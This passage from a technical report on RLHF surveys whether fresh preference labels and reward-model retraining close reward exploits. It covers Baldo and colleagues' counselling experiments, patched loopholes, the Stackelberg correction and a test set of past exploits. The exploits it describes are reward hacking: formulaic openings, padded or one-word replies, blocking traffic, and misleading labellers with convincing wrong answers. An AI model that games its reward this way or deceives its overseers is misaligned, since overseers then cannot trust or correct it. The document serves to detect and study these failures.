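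Keeping all the labels did even better, probably because there were more of them. Wolf and colleagues also tested whether repeated prompts made the sampled sets perform worse. Using each prompt exactly once did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats.

Wolf and colleagues' results don't show whether four rounds of 1,000 labels do better than one round of 4,000, which is the most useful comparison for setting a labeling budget. The latest-only reward model in the fourth round trained on 1,000 labels, but producing it took 4,000, because the first 3,000 were used to train the policies that led to the one whose outputs it learned from.

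### Tests with equal numbers of labels

Asghari and colleagues' experiment at Google DeepMind comes closest to measuring how much of the gap retraining closes. Their plot shows win rate against the number of simulated choices, so the offline and periodic policies can be compared at the same number of labels. The periodic and online policies both did much better than the offline policy, which used only labels for the starting model's outputs.

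Early stopping can't explain this, because Asghari and colleagues already kept the best saved version of the offline policy. The experiment is therefore evidence that fresh samples lead to better policies, and its policy is more than 20 times the size of Wolf and colleagues'. It doesn't measure the gap, because the plots show neither proxy scores nor KL.

In older work with human raters, Anthropic's researchers found in 2022 that crowdworkers preferred policies trained with online data to policies trained without it. But the online model had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One learned only from the original dataset, which contained mostly outputs of the initial models. The other learned from an even mix of original outputs, best-of-n samples and RLHF policy outputs,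 with about 15,000 comparisons of each.

They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, using only the helpfulness data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is the best public evidence that fresh labels help a large model when people judge the results. But RLHF outputs may not account for all of the gain, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. The prompts also differed, because each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's comparisons. The test involved only one pair of runs.

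Ziegler and colleagues' earlier experiment at OpenAI, in which the online policy won about 65% of the summary comparisons, also used the same number of labels for the online and offline policies. The online policy scored 3 points higher on news, but only 0.1 higher on Reddit posts, on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. They warn that the news difference could be largely noise, because repeating runs with human labellers was too expensive.

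The human votes call for the same caution, because the policy trained on 30,000 labels beat the 60,000-label one on most Reddit posts, which suggests that differences between runs can shift a win rate by 10 points or more. The online advantage is larger than that and appears in both datasets, but online and offline training each had only one run per dataset. Online training showed no such advantage on the two simpler style tasks, where the offline policy won 50% of comparisons on one and 48% on the other.

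In an older test, Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on labels collected only at the start of training with agents trained on the same number of labels spread over training. The labels came from the tasks' true reward functions instead of people, so labeller error couldn't affect the result.

Agents trained with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. This example probably overstates the problem for language models, because an SFT model already writes competent answers. The first labels on those answers cover far more of what a good answer looks like than labels on clips of an agent that has barely started learning.

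There seem to be no recent public trials comparing policies trained with and without fresh labels at equal label counts. Newer research on related questions gives mixed results. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trained Llama 3 models for counselling with DPO, using either an existing preference dataset or preferences between the model's own outputs. At 3 billion parameters, training on the model's own outputs gave consistently higher win rates. At 8 billion, it only matched the best checkpoints from offline training, but its performance was steadier, whereas offline performance rose and then fell. The experiment used just one round of outputs from the starting model, so it doesn't test repeated retraining.

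The table summarizes the experiments most relevant to retraining. In all of them, the judge, or the same pool of people, also supplied the training labels.

| Study | Policy | Gold judge | Rounds | Effect of fresh labels | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Robot and Atari agents | True reward function | Labels throughout training | Much better than labels at the start only | Not language models |
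| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million parameters | Contractors | 20 reward models | Won 64–65% on summaries, no clear gain on style | Large differences between runs |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers | Data pooled from several rounds | Crowdworkers clearly preferred the mixture | Best-of-n data in the mixture, one pair of runs |
| Wolf and colleagues, 2025 | 410 million parameters | 7-billion-parameter reward model | 4 | Gap narrowed each round, gains levelled off after about 3 | No single round with 4,000 labels |
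| Asghari and colleagues, 2026 | 9 billion parameters | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 full periods, or continuous updates | Much better than offline at equal label counts | No proxy scores or KL |

### Carrying the results to larger models

The direction of the effect probably holds for larger models, since it appears with policies from 410 million to 52 billion parameters and with both human and simulated judges, but the size of the effect in larger models is much harder to predict.

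Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size made little difference to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues note that they tested only two policy sizes. Reward model size did matter in their experiments, so a developer with a reward model hundreds of times the size of Wolf and colleagues' may start with a smaller gap, which leaves less for retraining to close.

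The 200-nat threshold is specific to Wolf and colleagues' setup. KL adds up over all the tokens in an output, and their policy wrote at most 256, so 200 nats means an average of at least 0.78 nats per token. With the same change per token, a 1,000-token answer would be about 780 nats from the starting model. Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats while writing full chatbot replies, so they changed less per token than the policies that collapsed. For teams with similar training, the smaller improvements at lower KL in Wolf and colleagues' curves probably matter more than the rescue from collapse.

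Simulated judges are also easier to track than people because a gold model applies the same standard in every round, whereas labelling companies replace staff, guidelines change, and tired labellers make more mistakes. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to correlate with one another, so a simulation may not represent the real setting. If a proxy shares errors with the gold model, the measured gap will be too small. Gao and colleagues' models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that more capable systems might learn to, which could break the trends they measured, and no published gap curve covers such a system.

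Outsiders can't easily make these measurements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had published all of its human preference data and explained how it collected them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference are the largest recent releases of such data. The textbook also says that nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI preference data trained the latest models.

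No one appears to have published a gap curve with people as the gold judge, a curve covering more than four rounds, or a curve for a frontier model. Cost is probably part of the reason. By the earlier estimate, detecting a true 55% win rate takes about 800 human comparisons, so measuring five points on the curve in each of four rounds would take about 16,000. That is 40% of the 40,000-comparison budget in the worked example.

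A team can test the effect of fresh labels on its own models with far fewer resources. In that example, the first reward model trained on 9,500 labels. After the fourth round, the team could train another reward model on 9,500 labels drawn equally from all four rounds, then train a policy against it from the SFT model with the first round's settings. The first policy already exists, so the test needs only one extra policy run and about 800 comparisons between the two policies, preferably from people who supplied none of the training labels. If people clearly prefer the new policy, fresh labels helped, because both reward models trained on the same number of labels. If people prefer it about half the time, that would suggest that the gains since round one came mostly from having more labels. Because Ziegler and colleagues' results varied so much, the team should repeat both runs with a second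 random seed before relying on the answer.

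## Checking whether an exploit is closed or replaced by another

A gap curve shows how much error a refresh removed, but not which errors. If the average gap halves, the old exploits may be gone, or the policy may have swapped them for others that do less damage. A closed exploit needs no more labels, but if each refresh only moves the policy to another exploit, the team will need new labels for as long as training continues.

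### A refresh aimed at known exploits

Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, ran the most direct test. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. Policy training ran for 200 steps, and in each step the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations.

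The outside measure was MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays the patient and another grades the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising, but its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Two other judge models graded the same conversations, and their scores also peaked early and then declined.

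The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply does no harm, but a counsellor who starts most replies that way sounds mechanical. On MindEval, the score for natural, unformulaic replies fell the most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training on the reward model alone, whatever the prompt.

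In a separate counselling run, a language model read the policy's replies during training and listed 20 undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour. Baldo and colleagues used the list to build new training pairs for the reward model. They had at least eight replies to each prompt, all written during training. The preferred reply showed none of the listed behaviours and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but showed at least one of them. They added the resulting pairs, about 15,000, to the original 30,000, so a third of the new training set targeted known exploits.

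The retrained reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. The language model listed 15 undesirable behaviours this time, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from those on the first list. As with Hong and colleagues' mathematics reward model, accuracy on a fixed test set did not reveal the problem.

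### Comparing the two lists

The paper prints both lists in full, and they overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. At least seven of the 15 behaviours on the second list closely match one on the first. The table gives examples.

| Behaviour | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking two or more questions at once | Listed | Listed |
| Restating the patient's words at length before a question | Listed | Listed |
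| Explaining the science behind a suggestion unasked | Listed | Listed |
| Opening with filler such as "Okay, so" | Listed | Not listed |
| Putting dashes between nearly all clauses | Listed | Not listed |
| One-word replies such as "Night." | Not listed | Listed |
| Asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it | Not listed | Listed |

Some exploits seem to have closed, some survived training on about 15,000 pairs aimed at them, and new ones appeared, including one-word replies. Many of the original exploits padded the reply, so the new pairs mostly taught the reward model to prefer replies without padding, and it may have learned to overrate brevity. Similarly, in the answer-length example, a reward model trained only on the second round's labels scores the shortest answers highest. Baldo and colleagues didn't test this explanation for the one-word replies.

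The lists are also a noisy measure. Each comes from a single run, and the language model reads only 32 replies at a time, so two runs against the same reward model might produce different lists. A policy trained over several turns of conversation against the original reward model produced a list of behaviours that only partly matched the first one. Repeating the first run with another random seed would show how much of the change came from retraining.

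The experiment covers one task and one retraining, with no human labels for the new pairs. A judge model identified replies that showed a listed behaviour, and the old reward model's scores determined which of the remaining replies were good enough to prefer. Using the old scores could have preserved exploits. If the old reward model overrated some habit that the language model hadn't yet learned to exploit, replies with that habit were more likely to enter the new data as preferred examples.

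The result is therefore good evidence against relying on synthetic pairs built from a list of known exploits. It is weaker evidence against retraining on human comparisons of the current policy's outputs, because people can mark down an exploit that nobody has listed.

### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues recommend leaving the reward model as it is and correcting its scores while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, produced the first list of behaviours. It works as follows:

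1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees which of them scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for a bad habit among the high scorers and describes it in a sentence or two. The habit has to appear in outputs for at least two prompts.
3. A second pass discards the description if an existing penalty already covers it. Otherwise, it joins the list of active penalties.
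4. A smaller judge model checks all of the policy's outputs against the whole list.
5. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled outputs trigger it any longer.

The policy then trains on

r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that y triggers)

where r is the unchanged reward model's score. On the Bradley–Terry scale, half a point is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of winning a comparison. A habit that adds less than that to the score no longer pays.

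| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The counselling scores are from MindEval, and the story scores are from a creative writing benchmark that runs from 0 to 100. Penalties raised the best policy's score and reduced the later decline. They also helped when Baldo and colleagues combined them with the retrained reward model. Over the last 50 steps of the counselling runs, the average reward score was 0.92 with penalties and 1.00 without. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference corresponds to only a 52% predicted chance that the unpenalized policy's typical reply is preferred. The unpenalized policy's slightly higher proxy reward came with a much lower MindEval score.

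Penalties suppress an exploit without closing it, because the reward model still overrates the behaviour. The most common habits in the counselling run persisted at low rates to the end, and their penalties had to stay active. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, lapsed, and had to be added again at step 45. The method also can't act before an exploit has appeared in several outputs. The habit of opening with "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty for it was added.

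This approach avoids retraining the reward model and restarting the policy, but the judge has to read every output. It also depends on the list-writing model to recognize a bad habit, so it has the limits of any model judge. The same model, GLM 5.2, graded the main benchmark results, so the agreement of the two other judges matters.

### Patches that block the wording

A written penalty can also miss variants of the behaviour it describes. The counselling run added separate penalties at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177 for what looks like one habit of explaining the reasoning behind a suggestion when nobody asked. The check for duplicates let all five through. Either the check was too loose, or the policy kept producing forms of the habit that the earlier descriptions didn't cover.

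In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found the second pattern over many more rounds of patching. They built 72 simulated environments, each with a set of written regulations and a score for outcomes under them, and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write strategies that raised the score. Whenever a strategy succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the system wrote a patch to close it and added that to the rules for the next step.

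Liu and colleagues ran five environments for 100 steps instead of 10. In most of them, the best scores came early. The policy still kept finding loopholes until the end, but later strategies scored lower and often used the same underlying mechanism in language that seemed to comply with the patches. The researchers attribute this to patches that addressed the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism intact. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many known loopholes the policy eventually found.

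These results come from a simulation in which a language model plays the institution, and they concern written rules, not learned reward models. They apply most directly to methods such as Dynalize, whose penalties are also written rules. A reward model retrained on comparisons might learn the mechanism behind the examples or only their surface features, and Liu and colleagues' experiments can't show which is more likely.

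### How the policy shapes its next reward model

Retraining is complicated because the policy produces the outputs that the next reward model learns from. Gauthier and colleagues analyse this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first by producing outputs and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on them. Ordinary policy training leaves out this response because it treats the reward model as fixed.

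They work out what the policy would maximize if its training did account for the response. For an output y to prompt x, the effective reward is

r_eff(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The effective reward is the reward model's current score for an output plus the effect that training on that output would have on the policy's later scores. The second term measures this effect as the product of I(x, y) and g. Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when its training data include slightly more of this output, and g is the direction in parameter space that raises the average score of the policy's outputs.

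Suppose the reward model overrates an output. Once labellers judge it, retraining lowers its score and the scores of similar outputs, so the second term is negative and the output is worth less than its current score. An underrated output gets a bonus. With some simplifications, and assuming the reward model learns from true scores instead of comparisons, the second term becomes

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

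where U is the output's true score and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training can change the score.

U is unknown during policy training, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the correction by subtracting the previous reward model's score from the new one's. If the last refresh lowered an output's score, they assume the score is still too high. The answer-length example shows the effect, with an invented weight of 0.6 on the change.

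| Answer length | People's score | Before the refresh | After the refresh | Change | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 320 words | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| 600 words | −1 | 5 | −1 | −6 | −4.6 |

Without the correction, the policy settles at about 320 words. The corrected score peaks at about 250 words, closer to the 200 words that people score highest in the table. The correction is too large at 600 words, but this does no harm because the policy should avoid answers that long.

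Training without the second term can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, labellers judge those outputs, and retraining on their judgments corrects the reward model's scores. By then the policy has moved on to other outputs the reward model has never learned to score, and the cycle repeats. In the worst case, retraining on such outputs also reinforces the errors the policy is exploiting.

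The formula depends on accurate labels. If labellers favour convincing wrong answers, the second term becomes a bonus for producing them, and training on the effective reward encourages the policy to mislead labellers.

### Reward model capacity

Two simulations by Gauthier and colleagues show how much the reward model's capacity matters. In the first, an action consists of 50 numbers, and only the first three affect its true value. That value peaks at one point and falls off on all sides, but the reward model can only fit a straight-line relationship. The ordinary policy put more and more weight on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its true value dropped while its reward score was high. The corrected policy ended close to the peak.

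A second simulation used a small neural network as the reward model, with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. The ordinary policy again fell well short of the optimum. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse without any correction to policy training. Keeping all past samples also brought the ordinary policy close to the optimum, even with the small network. Keeping the latest 500 samples instead of the latest one did not consistently help. These comparisons used five random seeds.

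These results are another reason to keep the old labels. A team that already keeps them and has a large enough reward model may have little need for the correction.

The test with language models was small. For each of 500 prompts, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote eight short outputs and trained on the highest-scoring one. The reward model could update only its final scoring layer, which by design limited how much it could learn. A frozen Llama model of the same size supplied the "true" preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each text.

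Gauthier and colleagues compared the resulting policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with a larger language model as the judge. Excluding ties, the version of the correction that used the true preferences won 63.2% of comparisons with ordinary iterated training, and the version that used only successive reward models won 54.6%. The second version tied in 374 of its 817 comparisons, and counting each tie as half a win lowers its win rate to 52.5%.

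The first version can't be used in practice, since a team that could look up people's true preferences for any output wouldn't need a reward model. The second is usable, but the evidence for it is a single run with a narrow, statistically significant advantage (p = 0.03, one-sided test). Both versions relied on the frozen model to label the reward model's training data. The experiment measured only which answers the judge preferred, so it doesn't show whether any particular exploit was closed.

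### Repairs that lasted

Control tasks provide evidence that a repaired reward can hold up when a policy optimizes it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a human-written reward formula by learning a correction to it. They tested this method on four tasks in which optimizing the formula is known to go wrong. In the traffic task, the formula rewards high average speed, and the policy learns to have self-driving cars block a motorway entrance so that no one can merge and slow the traffic. In a toy gardening task, the policy can stand at a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered.

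In each round, simulated labellers compared the latest policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The reference policy didn't have to be good, because it was only there to provide ordinary behaviour to compare with the exploit. The method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks within the label budgets tested. Several alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, fluctuated or got worse as labels accumulated, because small changes to the reward caused large changes in the policy.

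Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used the repaired rewards to train new policies with other random seeds, and these reliably did well. Many reward models failed this test in McKinney and colleagues' robot experiments. When policies trained for longer than they had during the repair process, performance was the same or better on the traffic and pandemic restriction tasks. On the fourth task, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, performance eventually got worse, so the repaired reward still contained an error that policies could exploit with more optimization.

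They also prove that once a new round leaves the policy unchanged, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels on every pair of behaviours that the two policies can produce. It doesn't guarantee the best policy, and they give an example where repair stops too early. The policy drops an exploit and settles on behaviour that is better than the reference policy's. Labellers therefore prefer it, and no comparison points to the better option that remains.

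Repair probably worked well here because the written formulas were right about most behaviour and wrong in only a few places. A reward model for open-ended writing has to judge far more kinds of output, so fixing one error leaves many others for the policy to find. The counselling results are closer to that case, although they differ from these results in both the task and the source of the labels.

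### Keeping a test set of past exploits

A team can find out which case it is in by testing for old exploits after every refresh. Baldo and colleagues' evaluation is a useful template. At the end of training, a judge checked replies to 1,000 held-out conversations for all 20 listed behaviours, including those whose penalties had lapsed. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of these behaviours.

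The test set needs two parts, because the reward model and the policy can change separately. The first part contains pairs of outputs for each known exploit. The outputs in a pair answer the same prompt and are as similar as possible, except that one contains the exploit, and people label which is better. The second part is a fixed set of prompts used to measure how often the policy produces each exploit. Neither part should be used in training, or the team will be testing what the reward model has memorized.

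After each refresh, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Score the stored pairs with the new reward model and compare its preferences with people's.
2. Once the new policy has trained, sample its outputs on the fixed prompts and count each past exploit. Count them in the starting model's outputs too, since some habits are normal at a low rate.
3. Search for new patterns in the highest-scoring outputs. Compare them with low-scoring outputs for the same prompts, and look for words, openings or structures that have become much more common since the last round.
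4. Have people compare outputs with and without each suspicious pattern. If they like it less than the reward model does, add it to the test set.
5. Run an outside measure on saved versions of the policy throughout training, and not only on the last one.

The stored pairs should include variants as well as exact repeats. A test for "Okay" would miss a policy that had switched to "Got it", which opens one of the paper's sample replies from the penalized policy. If the reward model gets the original pairs right and the variants wrong, it has learned to recognize the original wording but not the underlying exploit.

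A search for new patterns can start with simple counts. Listing the most common opening words would have revealed "Okay", and comparing word frequencies with the starting model's would have revealed "galactic". A language model can then look for patterns that are harder to count, such as replies that explain too much. Some of the patterns it finds will be harmless, so people should check them.

A count can miss rare exploits if it covers too few outputs. If a pattern appears in none of 300 outputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a verbal habit but not for dangerous medical advice, so checking for such advice requires a larger sample of the relevant prompts.

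When the search finds a new exploit, the team should also score its pairs with the old reward model. In the answer-length example, people would prefer a 200-word answer to a 320-word one by 0.1 points. The first reward model scores the 320-word answer 1.2 points higher, an error of 1.3, and the second scores it 0.4 points higher, an error of 0.5. The first reward model already overrated 320-word answers, so the refresh didn't create this exploit, but the policy had moved on to 600-word answers, where the error was larger. Replacing an exploit with a smaller one is still progress, and it is consistent with the average gains from several rounds.

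If the new reward model overrates the pattern but the old one doesn't, as may have happened with the one-word replies, the refresh caused the exploit. The team should then check how it built the new data before buying more labels.

### What the results mean

| Result of the tests | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right on the stored pairs, exploit rare in outputs, outside measure steady or rising | Closed | Keep the pairs and repeat the test next round |
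| Reward model still wrong on the stored pairs, exploit common | Not closed | Find out why the new labels had no effect |
| Reward model still wrong on the stored pairs, exploit rare | Suppressed | Keep the penalty or early stopping that holds it down |
| Reward model right on the stored pairs, new patterns found, outside measure falling | Replaced | Label the new patterns and stop policy training earlier |

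An exploit is most likely to close if it came from a gap in the labels and people can easily see what is wrong with it. The reward model also has to be large enough to fit the correction along with the old labels. An exploit is more likely to stay closed when there are few other ways to raise the score, as in the control tasks, or when policy training stops soon after quality peaks.

An exploit tends to survive when the labels favour it, either because labellers prefer it too or because the preferred examples contain it. It can also survive when there are too few new pairs or the reward model is too small.

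A new exploit is most likely to replace an old one in open-ended writing tasks with long policy training, particularly if the new data target only known exploits. Having people label random pairs of outputs from the current policy offers some protection. Training a small reward model only on recent labels risks a worse outcome, the return of old exploits.

The test set can't contain exploits that people fail to notice, such as convincing wrong answers, so the outside measure has to cover those. If that measure falls and the search finds no new pattern, it is safest to return to the policy version saved before the drop. The next batch of labels should then compare that version's outputs with later ones, and the labellers should have more time or better reference material.
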